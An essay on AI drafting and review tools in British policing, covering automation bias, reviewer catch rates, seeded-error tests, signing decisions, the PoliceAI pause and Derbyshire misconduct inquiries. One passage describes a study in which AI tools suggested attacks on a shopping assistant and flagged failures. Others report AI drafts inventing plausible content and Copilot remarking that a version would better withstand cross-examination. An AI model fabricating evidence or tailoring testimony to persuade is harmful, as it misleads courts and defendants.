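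The test set consisted of 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, totalling 118 minutes. News outlets had published 24 of them. Each system received the same recordings, divided into the same chapters, and described the events in each chapter with start and end times. The scoring covered 16 types of event, such as handcuffing, Taser use and roadside stop and search. The systems also transcribed the speech and labelled each line as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

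The researchers compared the results with a reference list of events. They counted an event as correctly detected if its type agreed with the list and its timing overlapped sufficiently. For a predicted interval $u$ and a reference interval $v$, they measured the overlap as

$$\text{IoU}(u,v)=\frac{|u\cap v|}{|u\cup v|}$$

and required at least 0.3. Suppose handcuffing lasts from second 60 to second 70, and a system places it from 65 to 75. The intervals share 5 seconds and together cover 15, so the overlap is 0.33 and the event counts as found. A five-second error is acceptable for finding the right part of a video. It is too large for establishing the order of events on Mill Road, where only four seconds separated the officer's question from the suspect's movement.

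An automated judge, which the researchers validated against blinded human labels, separately decided whether the recording supported each event that a system reported. The researchers' own system scored best on five of the six measures, but 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. It also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, though a quiet interview with two people would probably cause fewer errors than a crowded street.

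The best system's score for detecting events was 63.1 out of 100. This score, known as F1, combines the system's precision $P$ and its recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall were equal, both would be about 63%, and the system would have missed more than a third of the events. Perfect precision with 46% recall would give the same F1 score. An officer who wants to know how much a tool leaves out therefore needs to ask for its recall separately.

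The researchers call their collection a pilot stress test because publicly released footage over-represents severe and widely reported incidents, so these figures do not predict how the systems would perform in a police station. Routine encounters may be easier to describe, but the commercial models may have been trained on some of the footage, or on news coverage of it, which would inflate their results.

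Recording length is a more definite concern. Every system did worse on recordings that were long, noisy or from edited releases. Half of the test recordings lasted less than two and a half minutes. The London trial's recordings averaged about 15 minutes (12,212 hours in total), which is close to the length of the longest test recording.

The reference list may also be incomplete. Two other AI models proposed the events, and two people corrected the proposals against the footage. The researchers did not report how many events those people added or changed. If both models and both people missed an event, the scores would not count it as an omission when the system under test missed it too.

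The researchers propose separating tasks in which AI can merely assist from those in which someone must verify every output. Their design would help with verification because it gives each event a start and end time, so a reviewer can go straight to that part of the footage. They did not test whether reviewers with these timestamps would catch the AI's errors.

### What checking cannot restore

The officer can correct the Mill Road draft by comparing it with the video, but this may not undo the draft's effect on his memory. After reading that the suspect reached into his jacket, the officer may now picture the hand going in. The video shows whether the suspect did this, but it would not if the officer's arm had blocked the lens or the movement had come before he switched the camera on. The only evidence would then be his recollection, which reading the draft may have altered.

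The Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in 2026 in *R v FGD*, a rape case in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. According to Mondaq's *A Witness's Own Use Of AI To Prepare For Cross-examination*, a download of her phone revealed two documents she had made with AI. They summarised what she remembered and listed likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The defence argued that questioning could no longer separate her evidence from somebody else's. The trial judge agreed that a fair trial was impossible and halted the case.

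The Court of Appeal reversed that decision but shared the concern. Eastern Eye's *How a UK rape trial sparked a warning over AI-generated testimony* reports the judges' warning that an honest witness who reads AI-generated answers could unintentionally change the emphasis of her evidence, or start to believe that events had happened differently. The judges did not measure how often this happens. Like such a witness, an officer reading a draft report sees a fluent account, written by software, of something they are supposed to remember for themselves. Their positions differ, though, because the witness is rehearsing answers, which English law forbids.

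According to Mondaq's *Your Witness, Or The Chatbot's?*, the prosecution survived partly because the complainant had given an account at the time of the incident, years before she used the chatbot, and because there was a clear record of her exchanges with it. The court could therefore expect a jury to assess how far her evidence had changed. Officers can protect their own evidence in the same way, by recording what they remember before they open an AI draft and keeping the draft they then read. The draft alone would not show what they would have said without it.

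### Writing notes first or editing a draft

An officer who edits a draft starts with the software's choice of events, their order and most of the wording, and then looks for things to object to. In a study by Mustafa and Husain, people corrected events that AI models had proposed. Mustafa and Husain warn that such people may become anchored to the proposals, overlook events the models left out, and carry over the models' interpretations, especially of force and restraint. They did not measure this effect, but force and restraint are the parts of a police report that courts are most likely to examine closely.

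Writing notes first reverses the order. After the stop on Mill Road, four lines would be enough:

- asked for ID
- hand toward jacket
- took hold of right arm
- says he was at his sister's

The notes take a minute or two to write. In this example, when the officer reads the draft against them, he can see before anyone replays the recording that it says "into" where he wrote "toward", and that it leaves out the question about ID and the remark about the sister.

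Notes can also be wrong. After a struggle, the officer might sincerely but wrongly write that the man reached into his jacket, and the draft might repeat it. The video would reveal the mistake, and the notes would establish that it began with the officer. If the officer had written nothing down, nobody could tell whether he had misremembered the movement or picked up the error from the software.

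The main objection to notes is that they take up time the tool was meant to save, and an officer who has written a page of them may see little point in having the tool draft the report. For a stolen bicycle with no suspect, editing a draft without notes is probably enough. Notes are most worthwhile when the report will cover force, an identification, or what somebody said before a formal interview, because the officer's own recollection is likely to matter in those cases.

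Having notes does not make it safe to let software write everything else. In *Cornwall Council v M and F* (2026), an independent social worker gave the Family Court expert reports about three children. She testified that Copilot had generated one entire report from her notes, but maintained that the conclusions were her own. The tone and language were very different from hers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes two later reports that included Copilot's comments on its own drafting, including one that a version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. An attentive reader should have noticed these comments.

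The court could not place significant weight on the expert's evidence, partly because she had used AI and partly because the evidence lacked rigour and clarity. It treated transcription and help with spelling as low-risk uses, but was concerned that generating an entire report from notes amounted to AI authorship. An expert's opinions depend more on the author's reasoning than an account of a street stop does. Even so, a police officer who used a drafting tool to turn four lines of notes into a signed two-page report would face the same question about authorship.

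The notes are most useful if the officer saves them separately, with the time he wrote them, and does not alter them after reading the draft. For a victim's statement, the recorded interview can serve the same purpose. In *Gibson*, the Court of Appeal could accept the evidence about the balaclava and the fear of death because the victim had described both in her interview, before the officer gave the transcript to Copilot.

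## Measuring whether human reviewers catch errors

A force that relies on officers to review drafts has to test how well they do it. Writing notes first and then checking the draft claim by claim is a sound method, but the force cannot assume that officers use it at the end of a long shift, or that they catch the errors when they do.

### What automation bias involves

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it omits, because a machine produced it. Psychologists call the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. The officer on Mill Road makes a commission error if he signs the sentence saying that the suspect reached into his jacket, and an omission error if he forgets the suspect's remark about his sister because the draft does not mention it.

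Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested people on a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants who had a usually reliable automated aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

A reviewer who does not trust the tool at all can also miss an omission. An officer may be suspicious of all 600 messages on her screen, but she will not find the sister's message unless she looks at what the tool set aside. Training officers to be sceptical therefore mainly helps them catch errors in the material the tool shows them.

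### How police supervisors judged AI-assisted reports

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and former police officer, helped run two of the few experiments on police use of these tools. In the more recent one, he and other researchers asked 92 supervisors to assess 80 police reports without telling them which officers had written with AI. The supervisors had approved reports for an average of almost 22 years. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports.

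The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports lower for accuracy, by about as much as a drop from the 50th percentile to the 36th. But they approved about 22% of the reports in each group, close to earlier estimates of the share that supervisors approve at the first attempt.

The more worrying result is that supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them as often as the others. Draft One works from a transcript, so it leaves out anything the camera recorded that nobody mentioned. The ACLU takes the study to show that AI prose does not fool experienced managers. The supervisors' ratings may support that, but noticing weaknesses is little protection if it does not affect which reports they approve.

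The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.038, but the researchers tested six qualities, and a simple correction for six tests would raise the p-value to about 0.23. Supervisors rated AI-assisted reports lower on all six, but these results are not independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. The ratings also record supervisors' impressions, and counting errors by comparing the reports with the recordings might have given a different result.

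The study also casts doubt on some common advice. In *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, Dowd (2026), a retired police chief, tells supervisors to look for a sudden improvement in an officer's writing. This may sometimes work because a sergeant who has read an officer's reports for years has an advantage over the strangers in the experiment. Dowd also recommends comparing the report with the footage and asking the officer to describe the incident aloud. Those checks are better because they can reveal an error whether the officer or AI wrote the report.

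### How often reviewers leave AI drafts unchanged

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports (94%) without changing anything. The 71 students were looking for faults in an AI shopping assistant, and each worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. In the assisted session, one program suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted a report for the student to edit.

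The students also accepted most of the second program's flags. It reported a failure in 275 of 310 responses, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those 275. The researchers counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, which suggests that the students accepted many false alarms. However, some responses may have had a fault other than the one the student was trying to produce. Some students complained that the program flagged harmless answers.

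These students were not police officers, and their reports could not send anyone to prison. They also had an incentive to hurry, since the researchers had asked them to find as many failures as possible. An officer who expects cross-examination has better reasons to read carefully. But the median report in the assisted session was only 52 words long, so students could have read most reports in under half a minute each, while an officer may have to check several pages late at night.

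The AI raised the students' average success rate at finding faults from 4.0% to 14.2%, so a police force would be wrong to conclude from the unedited reports that the students would have done better without it.

Reading a flawed draft can also affect what the reviewer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and studied how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, reports that errors in such a report can distort memory and that active review partly protects against this. The participants had read about the incident rather than attended it, so the effect could be smaller for an officer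 who was there. The finding still supports writing notes before opening a draft.

### Whether AI saves time on reports

Police forces have a strong reason to want these tools to be fast. An independent review found that British policing could free up 38 million officer hours, and the College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* describes AI assistants as a possible source of large savings. Axon has advertised Draft One with a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Adams suspected that this figure came from officers' own estimates.

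Adams expected Draft One to save some time when he tested it with a police lieutenant in Manchester, New Hampshire. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

The Draft One group averaged about 30 minutes less per report, but the 95% interval ran from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. A few reports that stayed open for very long periods made the average almost useless. Among reports that took under four hours, the Draft One group took about two minutes longer, with an interval from roughly 6 minutes less to 10 minutes more. The other officers averaged about 51 minutes on these shorter reports, so an 82% saving would have been 42 minutes. The trial is strong evidence against a saving that large in Manchester, but not against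 a saving of a few minutes. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

The researchers suggest that many officers already use standard wording for common incidents, and that much of the work is entering details of people and property, which Draft One does not do. Careful checking may also explain part of the result, because officers were repeatedly told in training to verify the drafts. The trial did not measure how long officers spent checking or how many errors they found.

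Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months, and EFF reports that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the time it saved. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the first version of ADA, Hertfordshire's tool for drafting witness statements. ADA produced a draft two or three minutes after an officer's video call with a victim of domestic abuse. Officers then had to delete mentions of irrelevant people, put events back in order and replace words the victim had not used, such as "insidious".

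Most of the Hertfordshire officers who had used ADA thought it made statements faster. The evaluators concluded that extra checks cancelled some of the gains, and Adams, quoted by the ACLU, summarises their result as an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), officers testing another system estimated that it saved them almost 22 minutes per report, or about 42%. Such estimates are useful evidence of whether officers like a tool, but a force should time the work before counting the hours as saved.

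Measured time savings can be misleading. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* that officers who work faster may be accepting drafts uncritically, and that those who take as long as before may be thinking about them. A time trial therefore needs to measure errors as well as time.

### Two arguments against relying on human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested otherwise. He argues that these policies do harm because they let an agency adopt a faulty tool on the ground that a person will catch its mistakes, and let both the agency and the supplier avoid responsibility for the results.

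The arrest of Angela Lipps illustrates his concern. Vagle recounts that the manufacturer of the face recognition system required "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals". It is unclear how much corroboration police did before they obtained the warrant. The requirement made the tool sound safer than it was in practice.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval before adopting the algorithm. He does not conclude that they should remove the human reviewer. A police force that tested its reviewers would meet part of this demand, but a good result would not justify using a tool that is unsuitable for other reasons, such as bias against a group of suspects.

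Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a police force using general-purpose AI can save time only to the extent that it relaxes human review. The paper, dated July 2026, had not yet been peer reviewed. General-purpose AI here means systems built on large language models that can attempt almost any task someone describes. In Relins and Birks's account, a tool built for one task gives an officer a score, and she adds her knowledge of the wider case. A language model that summarises the evidence, however, does her own analytical work. To find an error in the summary, she must either already know the correct analysis, which makes the summary redundant, or do the analysis again herself.

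Their account is rather generous to single-task tools. The officer in the Dillon case allegedly had a lot of information that the face recognition system lacked, including the distance to Dillon's home, and left it out of his warrant application. But their main argument doesn't depend on those tools working well.

One reply is that the tool can be useful even when the officer already knows the right answer, because checking a draft can be quicker than writing one. The officer on Mill Road knows what happened there, so he can notice many errors without repeating any analysis. The draft also saves him some typing, which matters if writing the report takes half an hour.

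Radiology offers some support. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists wrote reports from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half the drafts. With the drafts, average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds (about 24%), with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. With only three readers, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. The result also depended on the radiologists examining the scans in both conditions, with the draft replacing only some of the writing.

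The reply seems to depend on that condition. An officer's own report usually meets it because he attended the incident, but a summary of 40,000 messages does not, because it is produced so that nobody has to read them all. Relins and Birks are right about the summary if the officer signs it as complete, but less persuasive if she signs only that each sentence is accurate, since she can check those sentences against a few dozen messages.

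In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as about as good as their own work. But they reported no significant time saving, because they remained responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything.

Links to the source can make a draft quicker to check, and ADA shows some of the material behind its output. But links cover only what is in the draft, so reviewers still have to look for omissions, which takes longer.

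Forces could also match the check to the risk, with a quick check for a stolen bicycle report and a full check for an assault report. Suppose a report takes 50 minutes to write by hand, 10 minutes with an AI draft and a quick check, and 45 minutes with an AI draft and a full check. If four in five reports need only a quick check, the average is 17 minutes per report, 33 minutes less than writing by hand.

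Relins and Birks object that nobody can reliably sort the reports in advance. A routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. A force could partly solve this by marking reports as lightly checked and requiring a full check before anyone relies on them for a charge, a warrant or a decision about someone's safety. Most reports about stolen bicycles would never need a full check. But a supervisor who reads a bland summary may not realise that there is a decision to make, and so would never ask for one.

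### Designing the work so that officers keep their skills

Ogbonna and colleagues summarise a workshop that PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, ran with the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office in November 2025. Over a day and a half, people from policing, government, industry and universities discussed and tested language models for translating recordings, transcribing interviews, summarising video and answering questions about case files. Participants considered human review essential but doubted that a general promise of it meant much, and one asked which human would be in the loop and when.

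The organisers recommend that suppliers add friction, meaning features that make the officer think before accepting an output. Participants who tested video summaries strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, partly because readers of a narrative infer connections that the recording may not support. The recommendation is sensible, but the workshop did not test whether people catch more errors with bullet points.

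The organisers also want experienced officers to have priority access to the tools. Hertfordshire officers made a similar point about ADA, and one would have barred anyone with less than two years' service. Such rules protect current cases, but they may create a problem later if new officers start using the tools before they have learned to do the work unaided.

LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* (November 2026) covers a report in which London Assembly member Marina Ahmad warns that officers may be unable to question a tool's answers without experience of the work that AI now takes over, such as going through evidence for hours and learning the language of drug dealing. She argues that officers become experts partly by doing this work, and she wants newer officers to keep doing some of it by hand. The workshop's organisers would have all officers occasionally complete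 tasks without the software.

Writing a statement during an interview can improve the interview. One Hertfordshire officer described noticing gaps while writing and asking the witness about them. ADA produced its draft only after the interview had ended, when the chance to ask had largely passed. But other officers said they listened better and asked better questions because they had to take fewer notes. Nobody in these sources has measured how an officer's ability to catch errors changes after years of using AI, so loss of skill remains a plausible prediction. A force could start measuring it by testing the same officers every year.

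### Why a low edit rate proves little

Many forces will be tempted to use the edit rate, because software can calculate it automatically. Suppose each draft contains at most one material error, meaning one that could affect a decision in the case, and officers edit a draft only to correct such an error. If a share $e$ of drafts contain an error and officers catch a share $d$ of them, then

$$\text{edit rate} = e \times d \qquad\qquad \text{errors left} = e \times (1-d)$$

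Two police stations can have the same edit rate of 5% but miss very different numbers of errors. If 5% of the drafts at one station contain a material error and its officers catch every one, they sign no reports with an error. If 40% of the drafts at the other contain an error and its officers catch one in eight, they sign 350 reports with an error in every 1,000.

Similarly, the 150 unedited reports in the student study would be harmless if the drafts were good, but the edit rate alone cannot show whether they were. A high edit rate is not reassuring either, because officers may replace words they dislike without correcting factual errors. To interpret a low or high rate, a force needs to know how many errors the drafts contained.

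### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A force can find out how many errors its officers catch by planting some, known as seeded errors, in test copies. It could run the test as follows:

1. Choose recordings of staged incidents or closed cases, and have two people correct an AI draft of each until they agree that it is accurate and complete.
2. Plant one material error in half of the drafts. Some should be false statements and others omissions, modelled on mistakes that real drafts have contained.
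3. Keep the copies on a training system that cannot send anything to a case file. Mark each one as a test and record every planted error before the test begins.
4. Give officers the drafts and recordings with their usual instructions and amount of time, but do not tell them how many drafts contain errors.
5. Count the planted errors that officers correct, and the changes that make an accurate draft wrong.

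The accurate copies are necessary because an officer who deleted every doubtful sentence would score well on false statements while ruining good reports.

In an invented example, 20 officers each review four drafts, two of which contain a planted error. They catch 26 of the 40 errors, or 65%. A common formula for the 95% interval around such a figure, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

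where $\hat p$ is 0.65, $n$ is 40 and $z$ is 1.96. The result is about 50% to 78%. The true range may be somewhat wider, because each officer reviewed two of the errors and a careless officer could miss both.

The total can hide an important difference:

| Type of error | Planted | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Omission | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
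| All | 40 | 26 | 65% | 50% to 78% |

These officers are good at spotting false statements in a draft but miss most of what it leaves out. A force that tested them only with planted false statements would have reported a catch rate of 90%.

To estimate how many errors reach signed reports, the force also needs to know how often real drafts contain errors. It can find out by comparing a random sample of first drafts with the recordings. Suppose 16 out of 200 contain a material error, or 8%. At that rate, 1,000 drafts a month would include 80 with errors. If officers catch 65% of those, they would sign about 28 uncorrected drafts a month.

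Based on the interval for the catch rate alone, the number of uncorrected reports could be between about 18 and 40. The 8% is also uncertain, because a sample of 200 is consistent with a true rate from 5% to 13%. If both figures were at the ends of their intervals, the number of uncorrected reports could be as low as 11 or as high as 64. The calculation also assumes that real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, and that about half of the real errors are omissions.

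Officers will probably do better in the test than at work because they know somebody is watching. They may also look harder when half the drafts contain an error than when about one in twelve does. The force can make the test more realistic by adding error-free copies, although reviewing each one takes officers' time.

Planting errors in live drafts would avoid some of these problems. Adams and colleagues list intentional errors among the features that Axon describes for Draft One, to make officers read and correct the text. Correcting an obvious absurdity can show that an officer read the sentence, but not that he compared it with the recording. A subtle error would be a better test, but an officer who missed it in a live draft would sign a police report containing a false statement planted by the force. That risk is a good reason to run the test only on copies.

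The 28 uncorrected reports are not enough reason on their own for the force to stop using AI, because officers also make mistakes when they write unaided. The force should have a similar group of officers write reports of the same incidents without AI, then count how many contain a material error. If 5% do, AI drafts with human review, at 2.8%, may be an improvement. If 1% do, the tool has made the reports worse, and the force would have to decide whether any time saved is worth it.

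If officers catch few omissions, the force should change how they review drafts, because officers who do not know what is missing cannot find it just by trying harder. The force might require them to list the important moments in the recording before they open the draft. It would then repeat the test with different recordings and new errors.

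## Deciding whether to sign, and who answers for errors

A catch rate describes how a group of officers performs on average, but DC Shah, who searched the friend's phone, has to decide what to do with one document. She may be unable to reconstruct part of the process behind it, perhaps because the supplier has replaced the model since her search or because nobody saved the first draft. She can sign anyway, sign and state what she couldn't reconstruct, redo the step by hand, or leave out the software's output.

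An officer's decision to sign should depend on whether the missing part of the record affects what the document claims. If she has checked every sentence of a report against a recording, she can say the sentences are true without knowing which version of the model wrote them. But if she certifies that she has dealt with everything on a phone, she needs to know what happened to the items nobody read. Without a record of the filters and the ranking, she has no basis for that claim, however carefully she read the rest.

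### Conditions for each type of document

| Document | Sign | Sign with a limit | Redo by hand | Leave the output out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness statement | Every line is the witness's own evidence | Some details come from a recording, and the statement identifies them | The witness can no longer separate memory from draft | A sentence has no source |
| Incident report | The officer has compared it with the whole recording | The camera missed something that matters | The report covers force, and the officer made no notes before reading the draft | Only the software describes the event |
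| Warrant application | The applicant has checked the facts and looked for an innocent explanation | The search is urgent, and the court learns what nobody has read | There is time to look further | Nobody can establish the basis for a match or score |
| Disclosure certificate | The officer has done everything its wording claims | Items remain unread, and the prosecutor knows how many and why | Nobody recorded what the software excluded | Software described an item that nobody has opened |
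| Summary for the prosecutor | The officer has checked it against all the material it claims to cover | It covers only the items the software selected | The prosecutor needs a complete account | A sentence has no source |

Adding a caveat to a witness statement rarely helps. A witness who doubts whether a sentence is hers should remove it or start the statement again from the original interview.

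The Federation of American Scientists points out that officers who testify months or years after an incident typically rely on their reports for the details. If the officer on Mill Road overlooks an error in March, he may therefore sincerely remember it as fact at trial the following year. If he can't reconstruct how the draft came to mention a weapon, he should settle the question while he still remembers the stop.

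A warrant applicant who cannot obtain the candidate list behind a face match should stop relying on the match as evidence, but he may still have to tell the court that the investigation began with it. The detective in the Osorio case allegedly left that out. If the remaining evidence is too weak to justify a warrant, the applicant should not seek one.

The disclosure certificate has prescribed wording, which DC Shah probably can't change on her own authority. Before she signs, she can explain the limits of her review in a note to the prosecutor and ask how to proceed. She has not reviewed everything, so she should refuse if the prosecutor wants an unqualified statement that she has.

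### Wording for a limited certificate

The essential sentence is "I reviewed the items shown; I did not review the items excluded." On its own, this doesn't tell a prosecutor whether the software excluded 12 items or 190,000. For the friend's phone, DC Shah could write:

> Exhibit KP/3 contains 200,000 extracted items. I reviewed the 10,000 items shown but not the 190,000 excluded. Filters removed 120,000 of the excluded items, and the other 70,000 ranked below a cut-off that DS Cole set because of the time available. The ranking used the query "stolen phone outside the shops". A colleague opened a random 1,500 of the excluded items and found three relevant ones, which I have added to the schedule. I expect other relevant items remain unread, and I do not know whether any would help the defence.

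The last sentence is uncomfortable to sign, and it should also worry whoever reads it. It makes the statement honest, but the cousin's voice note has still not been found. Reading everything else would take 380 working days, so the prosecutor has to decide which further searches to request. If the prosecutor files the note and treats the phone as fully reviewed, DC Shah's candour will have made no difference.

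A warrant applicant needs a shorter statement, such as "I have read 600 of the 40,000 messages on this phone. Software selected those 600. I do not know whether the others contain an innocent explanation." The Mill Road officer could write, "My camera did not record his hand. I describe the hand's movement from memory, and I noted it before I read the software's draft."

A statement of limits loses its value if a force adds the same paragraph to every document. Readers will soon skip it, and officers may treat it as permission not to check. A useful statement gives figures specific to the case and names the person who made each choice.

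Civil courts may soon require a simpler declaration. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has recommended that people declare to the court any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. A judge who saw such a declaration would know to ask questions, but might not learn what the signer left unread, which matters more in a phone search.

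### The PoliceAI pause

In June 2026, a national body made the same kind of decision for a whole class of documents. News organisations reported that Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, had told forces to pause some uses of AI in court documents. PoliceAI, which grew out of the AI work of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), formally launched a few days later, on 10 June, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026).

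Several forces had been using commercial tools to help turn interviews into court statements. Murray stepped in because nobody had properly assessed the tools, according to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, in its summary of the *Financial Times* report. He also warned against using AI to prepare disclosure schedules. ABC Color's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026), a Paraguayan news report, says his reason was the risk that a model will invent plausible content and so mislead a court.

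Accounts differ on how many forces had to stop. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* describes an order to forces across England and Wales, but also reports that Murray had intervened "in some cases". Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) refers to several forces. The narrower account seems more likely. The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police 'AI wild west'* (2026) explains that chief constables keep operational independence over what they buy, so it is unclear what Murray could have done if one had refused.

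Murray had not heard of any prosecution collapsing because of AI misuse, so the pause was a precaution. It was also limited, as he still favoured using AI to search street camera footage, sort large volumes of digital evidence and find images of child abuse, which spares officers from viewing them.

This division makes sense if the software only produces leads, because an officer can look at whatever it returns. But the permitted uses can also leave out evidence. If a permitted search misses footage of a suspect and the officer then writes that no other camera recorded the suspect, she has put the software's omission into a court document, even though she wrote the document without AI.

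Murray wanted technology in criminal justice to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". The phrase describes how sure a jury must be of guilt, and it is difficult to turn into a test for software. Take a statement with 40 separate claims, and a tool that gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole statement is correct is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$$

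so about a third of the statements would contain an error. For 99% of statements to be free of errors, the tool could get only about one claim in 4,000 wrong. A force would have to decide which figure it means before it tests a product, and whether to count the draft or the version an officer has corrected.

The pause was meant to be temporary, and the government still planned to roll out PoliceAI's tools in 2027 when it announced the centre's launch in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. LBC's *Head of UK police AI programme open to working with Palantir* reports that one tool checks the quality of evidence files and that PoliceAI aims to save six million hours of police time by the end of 2028. Announcing a national rollout before the trials have finished creates pressure for the tools to pass.

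### Two investigations in Derbyshire

Two separate inquiries each concern allegations about a Derbyshire detective's use of AI. When the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced the second inquiry, it did not say whether both concerned the same officer.

The first is a criminal investigation by Derbyshire Constabulary into an allegation of perverting the course of justice. In June 2026, the force said an officer had allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". It had removed the officer from frontline duties and made no arrests. Irish Legal News' *England* reports claims from unnamed sources that the detective used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and told it to make the statements as powerful as possible. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to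 get results he thought were justified.

Several rape convictions are under review. *Police officer being investigated 'for using AI to create evidential material'* (Henrys) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has contacted defence teams and courts in cases that the officer's conduct may have affected. The CPS has not said how many convictions are involved. Even if the review finds the convictions sound, victims will have waited months to find out.

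The second is a misconduct investigation by the watchdog. Derbyshire Constabulary referred a detective on 23 June after an internal review, according to the IOPC (2026). The detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal data into it. Investigators have told the detective that the allegations, if proved, could amount to gross misconduct, which can lead to dismissal. They are examining the detective's use of Copilot from May 2025 to June 2026.

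In a British investigation, "policy decisions" usually means the investigator's main choices, such as which suspects to pursue, recorded with the reasons. Courts and reviewers later use that record to reconstruct what the investigator was thinking. If software supplied the reasons, the record would be almost useless for that purpose, even if every decision was sensible.

The force had authorised Copilot in May 2025 to help officers draft reports and summarise information, but barred them from entering any operational, sensitive or personal data. These conditions are hard to follow together because almost any report about a crime contains a name, an address or an operational detail. An officer can use Copilot to summarise a training document, but one who pastes in an interview transcript for a summary breaks the data rule while using the tool for an authorised purpose.

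The IOPC gave roughly this warning in October 2026, when it wrote to the NPCC that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy was unclear, out of date or badly communicated. Its director general, Rachel Watson, wanted policies built around daily work, "not just a tick box", and training in how to apply AI rather than just awareness of the rules. Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* reports that she also told the *Financial Times* that misuse could cause trials to collapse. At the time, the IOPC had two independent investigations under way, and forces had handled others themselves.

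In June, Murray said that all forces had a good policy on Copilot and that each would tell officers to check everything it produced. Four months later, Watson was not sure that every force had a policy. Even if Murray was right, an instruction to check what Copilot produces does not cover what an officer may type into it.

### The moral crumple zone

Officers risk taking the blame for systems they barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to a highly automated system can absorb the legal and moral blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

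One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. They reduced the flow of cooling water, the core partly melted, and they received much of the blame.

A police log can mislead people in much the same way. If it records that DC Shah clicked "reviewed", a court may take this to mean that she reviewed the phone, when it means only that she reached the end of the list the software gave her. If the voice note emerges after a conviction, her name will be on the certificate, but the people who chose the product, set its defaults and allowed her 20 days may not be named anywhere.

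The opposing view is that personal responsibility keeps evidence truthful. Someone has to answer questions in court, and a signer who could lose her job has a reason to check carefully. In Thorne's view, the purpose of verification is to keep responsibility with a person who can explain where the evidence came from and why a court should trust it. If "the software wrote it" excused the signer, a dishonest officer could use that excuse for any false sentence.

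Judges already hold lawyers responsible for the filings they certify. NDTV's *British Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Fabricate Evidence* reports that Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, cancelled a civil trial in 2026 because both sides had filed briefs with invented citations. She also disqualified four lawyers, who had certified those filings. She warned about the risk of "serving as a rubber stamp when acting as local counsel", the locally qualified lawyer who files papers in a case that outside lawyers may largely run.

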